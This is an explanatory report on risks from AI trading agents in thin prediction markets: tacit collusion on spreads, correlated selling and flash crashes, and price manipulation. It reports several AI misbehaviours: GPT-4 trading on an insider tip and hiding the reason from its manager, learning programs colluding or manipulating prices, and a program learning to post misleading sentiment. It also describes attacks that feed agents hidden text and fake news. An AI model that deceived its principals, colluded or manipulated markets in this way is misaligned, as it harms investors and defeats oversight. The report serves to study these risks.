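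In the markets simulated by Lee and by Fish and colleagues, the products differ a little, so a seller who charges more keeps some customers. But Yes contracts on the same event are identical, and an order book always sells the cheapest first, so a maker who undercuts by a single cent can take all the business. Exchanges also commonly fill the oldest order first when prices are equal, so two makers at 55¢ wouldn't split the day's sales evenly, and the one at the back of the queue would have more reason to cut its price.

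Only agents that post orders can keep a spread wide. Robinhood's agents can't yet trade event contracts, and an agent that acts on news usually takes existing offers. The agents most likely to collude are therefore those that people connect to Kalshi or Polymarket themselves and instruct to earn the spread.

Some conditions in thin retail markets would make it easier for trading agents to collude. An obscure contract may have only two market makers, and their quotes are public, so each can tell when the other has posted a better offer. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, this kind of visibility accounted for most of the markup.

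Newcomers are a bigger obstacle to collusion. Suppose two agents each cost $1 a day to run, as in the earlier market-making example, and both take 3¢ on a contract that trades 1,000 times a day. A third agent that accepts 2¢ earns $20 on its first day. If the others respond and all three end up sharing a 1¢ margin, it still earns $3.33 a day, which is more than it costs to run.

In a contract that trades 100 times a day, the same newcomer earns $2 on the first day and then 33¢ a day, which doesn't cover its costs. The two original agents make $1.50 each and might be left alone. Collusion is in this sense safest in very thin contracts, though there is less to gain from it. But software that watches hundreds of contracts could still undercut the agents for a day, make $1 after costs and leave when they respond. Customers can undercut them too, by posting a limit order inside the spread instead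 of accepting the offer.

An expiry date should make collusion harder. If both makers know that a contract stops trading on Friday, neither can punish the other after Friday, so both will cut their prices that day. Since they will cut prices on Friday anyway, nothing discourages a cut on Thursday, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. This argument fails if nobody knows which day will be the last. A contract on a drug approval may settle on any day before its deadline, so its makers always have some chance of meeting again the next day.

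It also fails if the same makers meet in the next contract. Every asset in Dou and colleagues' simulation expired after one period, and the programs still punished each other in the following one. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) covers goods that must be sold by a certain date, such as hotel rooms and tickets, and reaches a similar conclusion about learning programs that remember earlier rounds against the same rivals. Contracts on each day's temperature, or on Bitcoin's next five minutes, bring the same makers together repeatedly, unlike a contract on a single county election.

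It is an open question whether language models would reason backwards from a deadline. Lee's experiment couldn't test this because Lee told the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. Fish and colleagues' instruction about sooner profits failed, which suggests that models don't weigh the future as the formula assumes.

The other market makers may not be language models. Professional firms, Kalshi's own trading affiliate and ordinary people also post orders, and the Q-learning experiment suggests that a language model may struggle to coordinate with software that works differently. If Robinhood's in-app agents, which use OpenAI or Anthropic models, began making markets, the nearest case in Lee's table would be the one with two Claude and two GPT sellers. Those sellers earned about what they would under competition, but buyers still paid $1.55 for a product with a competitive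 price of $1.33.

### Evidence from live markets

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Lee summarises work by Assad and colleagues, who found that where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* gives the increase in retailers' margins as 38%. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, since one station can't collude alone. But petrol retailing lacks the two strongest obstacles to collusion on event contracts, because opening a rival station takes years and petrol sales have no final day.

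Dealers have done something similar without AI. US shares used to trade in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5¢. Dou and colleagues cite 1994 research by William Christie and Paul Schultz into why Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths. If every quote is an even number of eighths, the spread can't be narrower than 25¢. A habit like this is easy to follow and check, and a language model could pick one up as readily as a person, perhaps by quoting only in multiples of 5¢.

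According to Goldstein, nobody has comparable evidence about AI traders because no available data show which market participants use which algorithms. Trading records from event contracts are suggestive at most. Bartlett found that makers earned more on Kalshi contracts about a single company or person. Collusion could explain this, but so could customers who overpay for Yes or a shortage of makers.

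A record of quotes over time would be more informative than a record of profits. The makers are probably colluding if one undercuts, the others cut too, and all of them later return to the old margin. If the others ignore the undercut and lose the business, they may just be careless, like the Gemini and Claude agents in Lee's later rounds. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from Polymarket's ledger of completed trades, but they could start to if they saved the live order books of thin contracts for a few months.

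## Whether similar agents can set off a flash crash

Agents can also hurt other traders without colluding, by making the same trade at the same moment. If enough of them sell the same contract at once, they can cause a flash crash, in which the price falls a long way before anyone steps in to buy, then recovers once buyers see that no outside event explains the drop.

Similar agents could probably cause a flash crash in a thin contract, where a few dozen small orders are enough. The evidence is indirect and consists of a 2010 crash that predates large language models, some tests of how alike the models behave, and simulations that leave out the disappearance of buyers, which caused most of the damage in 2010.

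### Half an hour in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $55,000 at the time that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

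Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials named as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had sold that many contracts in a day once before, partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

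High-speed trading firms bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold some 2,000 of these while the fund's program kept selling, and the price fell about 3%. The firms also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If fast traders swapping the same contracts raise the volume to 30,000, it will sell 2,700, although no new investor has arrived to buy them.

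In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staffs called this a "hot potato" effect. Trading volume was high, but few real buyers were left. Standing orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but no trades could go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the fall.

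The disruption was worse in shares than in the E-mini. Many firms that normally post orders to buy shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads, and a significant number stayed out.

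During the crash, wholesale firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges instead. Many were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, and there were few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody expected to be filled. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, but not the trades of customers who sold at half the earlier price.

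### What started the fall and what made it worse

The fund's sale triggered the crash, but the size of the sale alone doesn't explain it. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, but the price rose fast during those sales because buyers had returned.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines trading records for more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It identifies the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. On earlier days these accounts did about a third of all trading, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group was likely to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

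The fast traders' habits hardly changed as the price fell. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the traders' holdings with the price second by second and found nearly the same pattern as on the three previous days, whereas the slower market makers' pattern did change. The fast firms kept buying and quickly reselling when few people wanted to be the final buyer. Because this was their usual behavior, a regulator who had checked their programs on an ordinary day would have seen nothing wrong.

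Fast traders often seem to use up standing orders during flash crashes, when other traders most need them. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found this in the stock market, even when the exchange rewarded the fast-trading firms for supplying orders. The buyers were slower traders, who bought at a discount.

Similarity between firms made the 2010 crash worse mainly through their automatic stops. Each firm had a sensible rule for leaving a market it no longer understood, but the rules were alike, so the firms left together. The initial sale came from a single program, so the crash is better evidence that similar traders can deepen a fall than that they can start one.

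### How a few dozen agents could do it

Thin contracts make starting a fall much easier. Even at its worst, the E-mini had $58 million of standing bids. An obscure event contract might have a few hundred dollars on an ordinary day. Here is an invented book for a contract with a true 50% chance of paying out:

| Bid | Contracts wanted | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48¢ | 300 | 300 |
| 45¢ | 300 | 600 |
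| 40¢ | 400 | 1,000 |
| 30¢ | 500 | 1,500 |
| 10¢ | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Sixty agents read a news story about the event, and each decides to buy or sell 25 contracts, with equal odds. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out. The typical imbalance (one standard deviation) is 25 × √60, or about 194 contracts, which the 48¢ bid can absorb. If the agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the typical imbalance is 25 × √(60 + 60 × 59 × 0.5), or about 1,070 contracts. If that imbalance is on the sell side, the price falls to 30¢.

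Agents can then deepen the fall in much the same way as the programs of 2010. If 20 customers have each told their agents to sell 50 contracts when the price drops below 35¢, their 1,000 contracts use up the remaining 30¢ bids and 570 of the 10¢ bids, and bring in $186 for contracts worth $500. An agent posting bids might have instructions to withdraw when prices move quickly, as the share-trading firms' systems did. Other agents might treat 30¢ as a sign of bad news and sell too.

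The fall could also spread to larger markets through plans like Public's, which can sell shares in response to an event contract's price.

Language-model agents take seconds or minutes to decide, so they couldn't pass contracts back and forth thousands of times in 14 seconds. But a thin contract can run out of buyers without such rapid trading. Slowness may even prolong the fall, because the people and programs able to correct it might not be watching. Agents that run on a schedule could also act together without any news. If thousands of customers ask their agents to check the market when it opens each morning, the agents' orders will arrive within the same few minutes.

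The example depends on the correlation, and 0.5 was an invented figure. Several experiments have tried to measure it.

### Why adding agents doesn't average out their quirks

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's order into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and what the asset is worth, as when an agent buys a share worth $120 because it is trading at $100. The leftover part comes from everything else, such as a habit of buying after a rise or a reaction to the tone of the commentary.

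Like the forecasting errors described earlier, leftover parts cancel out only if they differ from agent to agent. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's leftover part, ρ the average correlation between two agents' leftover parts, and N the number of agents. The variance of their sum has N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

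(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged, because ρσ² does not depend on N. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² a risk floor. They estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48, close to the invented figure in the sixty-agent example.

| Agents | Variance with the estimated correlation | Variance if agents were independent |
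|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.00021 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.000021 |

Increasing the number of agents from ten to a thousand makes almost no difference. Ross and colleagues checked the formula on randomly drawn groups of two to eight models, so the rows for 100 and 1,000 agents are calculated from the formula and were not tested.

The estimates come from an experiment in which seven models each responded to 64 invented market situations that varied in how far price was from value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each situation, removed the part explained by the gap between price and value, and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

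Pairs of more capable models were more alike. The models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test, together with whether they came from the same company, accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. On this evidence, if some Robinhood customers chose OpenAI and others chose Anthropic, that would do little to make their agents differ.

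The link between capability and similarity is less secure than the statistics suggest. With seven models, each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects many results. The weakest model, a small Llama model from Meta, may have looked different from the others because its answers were erratic. The strongest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 are even more alike.

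### When agents know the value, and when they are all wrong

Similar agents can make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues put agents into a simulated market for one asset, alongside noise traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. With every model tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced noise traders. When agents made up the whole market, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on a given gap between price and true value, although it was the weakest of the three on general tests.

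This supports the view that agents help, but the researchers gave every agent a noisy estimate of the asset's value. Agents trading event contracts must estimate this themselves, and the four models Tao and colleagues tested did so less accurately than the market price.

In another version of the simulation, every agent also read eight pieces of commentary each round. In some runs these were ordinary remarks with no overall direction, and in others all eight claimed that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one. Every order moved the price towards its true value when the remarks were ordinary, but when they were false, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Errors grew as agents replaced noise traders, and when agents made up the whole market they were five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

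The agents were following instructions in a text, so the result is stronger evidence about trusting a shared source than about independent misjudgement. An event contract can easily have a single influential source, such as a news report with an honest mistake or a planted story. The simulated market also had no better-informed traders. A real contract might attract someone who had read the original document and was willing to buy from the misled agents.

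Neither simulation reproduced a flash crash. The false commentary went on for all 100 rounds and kept the price wrong throughout, whereas a flash crash reverses. The market maker also kept a fixed 0.5% spread and never withdrew, so the simulations left out the cause of the worst falls in 2010. The one result that points towards crashes is that volatility rose with the share of agents, even when the commentary was neutral and prices were closer to the true value on average.

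Ross and colleagues have no results for thin markets. They represent thinness as how far the price moves per unit of average net buying, and they define this number in their appendix but don't report what happens when it changes. Their equations do imply a danger. Claude Haiku's agents bought about 1.25 units for every dollar the price was below the true value, so a $20 gap would lead each to buy 25 units.

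- If the price moves 20¢ per unit, it rises by $5 and closes a quarter of the gap.
- At $1 per unit, it rises by $25 and ends up $5 too high.
- At $2 per unit, it rises by $50 and ends up $30 too high. The agents then sell 37.5 units each, the price falls by $75, and it is now $45 too low.

In a thin enough market, the swings grow each round even though every agent estimates the value correctly. Real agents would soon run out of cash, and they could avoid the problem by using limit orders, since a buy order capped at $120 can't push the price to $150. The danger comes from many agents sending market orders in response to the same out-of-date price.

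### Ten copies of one model

A prediction market tests more directly whether a crowd of agents is wiser than one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet on 50 questions at a time. Each question came from a test of common misconceptions and had one right and one wrong answer.

Their market used an automated pricing rule in place of an order book. The rule always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. It tracks a cost that depends on how many Yes shares (y) and No shares (n) traders have bought:

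C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of Yes is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, and b sets the market's depth. Begin and colleagues set b to 100. Before any trades, Yes costs 50¢. The first 100 Yes shares cost about $62 and raise the price to 73¢, and the next 100 cost about $81 and raise it to 88¢. Moving the price further from 50¢ gets more expensive, but traders can always get a quote.

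The agents' errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.70. By the usual formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty agents were equivalent to about 1.5. (The same calculation with Ross and colleagues' figures gives a ceiling of 0.021/0.010, or about 2.1, however many agents there are.) The market of ten got 67.6% of questions right and a single agent got 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

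Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the Tulu 3 family of open models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. It also raised the large version's forecasting accuracy from 68% to 78%.

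Mixing models helped. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ross and colleagues found that the company doesn't matter, but they compared different models with one another, never a model with its own copies. Both results can hold if markets are most uniform when everybody uses one model, and switching to another company's strong model still leaves much of the similarity.

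Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the market less accurate. Customers' own instructions might have a similar effect, unless most customers write something like "buy if the news is good".

These figures may overstate the problem for trading. Questions about misconceptions lead models to the same mistakes, the agents couldn't search for information, and the models were small and are now old. The experiment also measured wrong answers rather than falls in price, since a rule that always quotes a price can't run out of buyers.

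### Agents that ignore the crowd

Experiments at the Federal Reserve appear to show that agents are less prone than people to follow one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 study of 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with language-model agents. The models were Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Claude.

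The traded asset is much like an event contract. It starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each informed trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see what earlier traders did, and they state in advance how they would trade on each colour. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either colour because others have been buying is herding.

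The table gives results for the version in which traders can't be sure that any news exists. Most of the remaining decisions were to act on one colour and stay out on the other, or not to trade at all.

| Decision | People | Agents | Agents told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
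| Made the same trade and followed the crowd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The agents avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information. In one session, earlier traders had mostly bought, and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 received a blue signal, calculated that the asset was worth 30, and chose to sell. But the earlier purchases were strong evidence of good news, and a trader who considered them would have valued the asset at 83 even with the blue signal. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to decide optimally, the agents herded in nearly half their decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15. Customers who keep whichever instructions earn the most could end up with agents that herd.

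The more basic problem is that each trader in this experiment had a separate signal. Agents that read the same news with the same model in effect share one signal, so they can all make the same trade without copying each other. Suppose nine traders each have a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, most of the traders are wrong about 10% of the time. If all nine have the same signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee define herding as copying others against one's own information, and they say the effects of everyone using similar models are outside their focus.

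They also found that colour affected how agents used their signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, agents used their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and agents traded in exactly the wrong direction in a quarter of decisions. A confusingly labelled announcement could mislead many agents in the same way.

A flash crash also involves a race to sell, because the first seller in a thin book gets 48¢ and the last may get 10¢. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar race to withdraw from a simulated investment fund. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to repay anyone who leaves early, and those who stay bear that loss, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

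When the fund's prospects were middling, language models with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do, and only some of them left. Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error kind that learned to collude in simulated markets, moved together. If the fund's investment could also default, these programs withdrew far too often, apparently because early losses had put them off staying. This suggests that language-model agents are less likely than learning programs to panic together. But when each language model received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's health, the models formed a common expectation and acted on it. Harmful withdrawals by language models also rose steadily as the fund's assets became harder to sell, which is the best experimental sign that thinness matters for such agents.

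Records of real trading haven't settled the question. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, used American funds' regulatory filings to test whether investment advisers who disclose using AI earn similar returns or sell the same assets in bad times. These funds' returns moved together no more than other funds' returns did. Estimates of shared selling in bad times were slightly higher but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The disclosures don't show which model an adviser uses or whether it makes trading decisions, so the filings can't rule out similar behaviour among agents that share a model.

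### Forced selling

Buyers of event contracts normally pay the full price at the start and can't lose more than that, so no lender can demand more money or sell the contract when the price drops. This removes the forced selling that contributes to many severe market falls. A holder who ignores a plunge from 50¢ to 10¢ still receives $1 if the event happens. The plunge causes losses for people who sell during it, either by hand or through automatic orders.

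The limits of $0 and $1 should also attract buyers. Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely and sees an offer at 10¢ can lose at most 10¢ and could gain 90¢. In the sixty-agent example, the 570 contracts sold at 10¢ cost their buyers $57 and were worth $285 at 50¢ each. Share prices have no upper limit, and a buyer during a crash can't easily tell whether a company is in real trouble. An event contract is easier to value, but this helps only if someone is watching the market.

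Forced selling would return if customers traded on margin, which means paying part of the price and borrowing the rest. If the price falls far enough to put repayment at risk, the lender or broker sells the contracts whether or not the customer wants to. Suppose the book of bids is the same, but some customers hold 1,100 contracts on margin and would be forced to sell at different prices because they borrowed different amounts. Then one trader sells 600 contracts.

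| Seller | Contracts sold | Price reached |
|---|---|---|
| The first trader | 600 | 45¢ |
| Broker, for customers with a 45¢ selling point | 400 | 40¢ |
| Broker, for customers with a 40¢ selling point | 500 | 30¢ |
| Broker, for customers with a 30¢ selling point | 200 | 10¢ |

Because some customers borrowed, one ordinary sale takes the price to 10¢, and every customer who held on margin is out of the market before the price can recover. Without borrowing, the price would have stopped at 45¢ unless other holders had chosen to sell.

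Lending against event contracts is also riskier than lending against shares, because one side of every contract ends up worth nothing, often within seconds of the news. A customer who puts down 10¢ and borrows 40¢ to buy at 50¢ leaves the lender with a 40¢ loss if the event doesn't happen. Lenders would probably ask for large deposits or close positions before the result is due. Closing positions early would concentrate forced sales in the final stretch of a close contest, when market makers withdraw much of their depth, as Zang and colleagues found on Polymarket.

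Borrowing could also make agents act alike when their opinions differ. Positions on the crypto futures platform that Barton and colleagues described were typically worth five times the stake, so a 20% move against a position would wipe out the stake. Agents that bought at about the same price for different reasons would therefore have to sell at about the same time.

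## Whether agents can manipulate a thin market or be fooled into moving it

The same thinness that lets a few dozen agents crash a price by accident makes it cheap to move one on purpose. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, describes market manipulation as practices intended to distort a price temporarily, whatever the real supply, demand or value. In event contracts a manipulator has three possible targets:

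- the contract's own price, which moves when the manipulator trades the contract
- the event or reference price that decides who gets paid
- the beliefs of other traders, who then move the price themselves

An agent might discover any of these by pursuing profit. It might also be the trader whose beliefs someone else is moving.

### Pushing a price up and selling to followers

Moving a contract's price doesn't change what the contract pays, so pushing the price costs money unless somebody else reacts. In the first section's example, a buyer took the price of a contract with a 50% chance from 52¢ to 61¢ and paid $287 for contracts worth $250. If the buyer did this to push the price and then sold all 500 contracts to followers at 61¢, the gain would be $18. If nobody followed, the buyer would hold contracts that lose $37 on average. The push is therefore profitable on average only if followers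 buy more than two times in three.

Older research suggests that prediction markets can correct manipulated prices, but this depends on well-informed traders watching the market, and an obscure contract may have none. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites work in which manipulators attracted better-informed traders who profited by correcting the prices, and a historical study in which manipulated prices soon returned to their earlier levels.

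*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, examines manipulation by trading programs that plan. The programs in their earlier work, which colluded in simulated markets, only reacted to past results. The new ones also anticipate how the market will develop and choose today's orders accordingly. As Goldstein describes the result, when the asset's value rises, the programs buy together, without exchanging messages, and push the price above the new value. Investors who buy because the price is rising join in. The programs then sell, the price falls back to the true value, and those investors bear the loss.

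This simulation rests on several assumptions, and thin event markets meet only some of them.

The programs need followers, and other agents may provide them. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders form strongly extrapolative beliefs, expecting recent price moves to continue, and act on their expectations more consistently than human investors usually do. Hansen and Lee's agents, by contrast, mostly ignored what earlier traders had done. This may be because Hansen and Lee gave each agent a private signal to rely on. An agent with only a price chart is more likely to follow other traders.

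The programs also have to know the asset's value to tell how far they have pushed the price above it. Few obscure contracts have several traders who all know the true odds. The programs must trade with each other often enough to learn, and five-minute Bitcoin contracts let them do so 288 times a day. The $1 limit on payouts makes an inflated price easier to recognise than it would be for a share. Joint manipulation of this kind therefore seems most plausible in recurring contracts on asset prices, and least plausible in one-off contracts on local events.

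A single program can learn to manipulate too. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that, as long as prices weren't too volatile, a learning agent found profitable manipulation even from fairly little data and without being told how prices respond to orders. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a learning agent profited from the predictable herding of simulated retail traders. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to distort a financial benchmark.

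Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, explains why ordinary testing may not reveal manipulation. A program can discover manipulation only if prices react to its own orders. Recorded prices don't, so a program that learns only from past data won't discover it.

Retail language-model agents don't learn from profits in this way, but their training data includes writing about market manipulation, and they might try it without practice. Ren and colleagues describe the closest test, an insider-trading experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received a tip from an insider. GPT-4 acted on the tip in most runs and generally hid the reason from its manager. The strongest instruction against illegal trading cut the rate to almost zero. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and trading on a tip is much simpler than carrying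 out a plan to buy, wait and sell.

### Moving the price that decides the payout

A manipulator who can change how a contract settles doesn't need other traders to follow. Contracts on asset prices make this possible, because anyone can trade the asset. Someone holding a contract that pays if Bitcoin finishes higher can buy Bitcoin just before the deadline. This is profitable if the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of briefly moving Bitcoin's price.

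Dai and colleagues modeled this. In a simplified version, Bitcoin trades twice before an "Up" contract settles, and 30% of ordinary Bitcoin traders know where its value is heading. Bitcoin's market maker doesn't know who is informed, so it raises its price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale. With no manipulator, an early sale followed by a late purchase returns Bitcoin to its starting price, and the Up contract then has an even chance of paying. Across all sequences of trades, the contract pays half the time, so 50¢ is a fair price.

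Now suppose a manipulator occasionally buys the Up contract. If the early Bitcoin trade is a purchase, the contract is already winning and she does nothing. If it is a sale, she buys Bitcoin just before settlement. Bitcoin's market maker can see that somebody bought the contract, but not whether it was the manipulator. Because a late purchase might now be an attempt to move the price rather than a trade based on information, the market maker raises Bitcoin's price by less in response. After an early sale and a late purchase, Bitcoin ends slightly below its starting price, and the contract's chance of paying drops from 50% to about 37%.

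Bitcoin's market maker discounts late purchases because they might be manipulation, which hurts ordinary buyers of the Up contract even when no manipulator is present. They still pay 50¢, but their contracts now pay out only 47% of the time. The manipulator also pays 50¢, but her contract pays out about 69% of the time because she can make the late purchase happen. After spending an average of 14¢ a contract on pushing up Bitcoin's price, she gains about 5¢. She buys only about one contract in 25, because frequent pushes would lead the market maker to discount late purchases even more.

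The market maker sells Up contracts to both the manipulator and ordinary buyers, and the contracts it sells are worth about 48¢ on average. Competition can't push the price down to 48¢, because the Down contracts it sells are also worth about 48¢. One Up and one Down together pay $1, so a maker who sold both at 48¢ would lose 4¢ on each pair. The maker therefore charges 50¢ for each contract and keeps the difference. It loses about 19¢ whenever it sells to the manipulator, but more than recovers this by earning 3¢ from each of the many ordinary buyers.

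Dai and colleagues' formulas, with the values they use for illustration, give this division of what ordinary buyers lose on every 100 contracts sold:

| Who receives the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The contract's market maker | $2.04 |
| The Bitcoin market, as the cost of pushes | $0.56 |
| The manipulator, as profit | $0.20 |

The maker gets ten times as much as the manipulator without doing anything wrong. An ordinary buyer wouldn't see the loss in the spread, because the spread is zero. This result requires Bitcoin's market makers to watch contract orders and know roughly how often manipulators appear, which is a lot to assume.

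### What happened on Polymarket

Polymarket launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract on February 12, 2026. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of contracts that were close to even just before the end, where moving the price was most likely to change the outcome. In those cases about a quarter of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders reflected little new information.

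They then classed the tenth of contracts with the most unusual last-moment trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these contracts, a side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal contracts. The suspicious bursts came disproportionately at night and at weekends, when an order of a given size moves Bitcoin's price most.

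Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Together, these accounts made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts, a large sum for one type of contract over two months. Retail traders lost $7.6 million on those contracts and market makers lost $0.6 million. Makers earned $3.1 million on the other contracts. This fits the model, in which makers lose to manipulators and recover the money from everyone else, but makers also had other sources of profit, such as customers who overpaid.

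The evidence about particular accounts is weaker than the evidence about prices. Dai and colleagues selected the 821 accounts because they had won on those contracts, so some may have been lucky. A large order placed for an innocent reason could also have changed a result. For example, market makers might have been trading Bitcoin to offset their risk, but they would have had little risk left to offset when the result looked nearly certain, and little reason to wait until the last seconds.

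A rule change in August provides a better test. Bloomberg reported the first version of the study in July, and the next month Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer changed who won. Even before the change, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown only a 7% increase in last-moment trading, so a longer contract also seems to help.

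These records don't show whether language models were involved. A simple bot is better suited than a language model to a trade that has to arrive within a ten-second window. A language-model agent that buys these contracts for a customer is more likely to be the ordinary buyer in the model, who pays 50¢ for a 47% chance of winning.

### A program that learned what to post

Byrd tested whether a trading program would learn to influence other traders' beliefs. The program could buy or sell shares about every 30 seconds and could also choose a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small Llama model from Meta then wrote a social media post in that mood. A second program read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction most of them favored. Byrd ran both programs in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine heavily traded symbols on five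 days, and kept the posts offline to avoid accidental securities fraud.

The trading program's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its choices meant. It made an average of $803 a day when it could post, about 50% more than the $533 it made when it couldn't. Byrd concludes that the program had learned to use its posts to make the other program trade in its favour.

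The $803 is weak evidence of how much such a program would earn. The program that read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from the replayed historical orders, which belonged to traders who couldn't react to anything. Results also varied by roughly $2,000 a day in either direction on most of the stocks, and with 180 trials in each condition, a difference of $270 could be partly chance. Byrd also measured both conditions on the same hours that the program had trained on. The experiment is still good evidence that a profit-seeking program can be given the means to mislead people without anyone asking it to.

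An event contract might offer a manipulator more. Byrd's stocks were among the most heavily traded in the world, while a few persuaded traders can move the price of a thin contract by several cents. The program also wrote about 150,000 posts during the tests, more than any human promoter of an obscure contract would attempt.

### Agents that believe a planted story

Anyone who can influence what agents read can move a market without trading against them first. Ren and colleagues collected tests in which trading agents received altered information.

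| What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters and hidden text | Annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by up to 17.70 |
| Fake financial news, revised in response to the agent's reactions | 69% of items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade |
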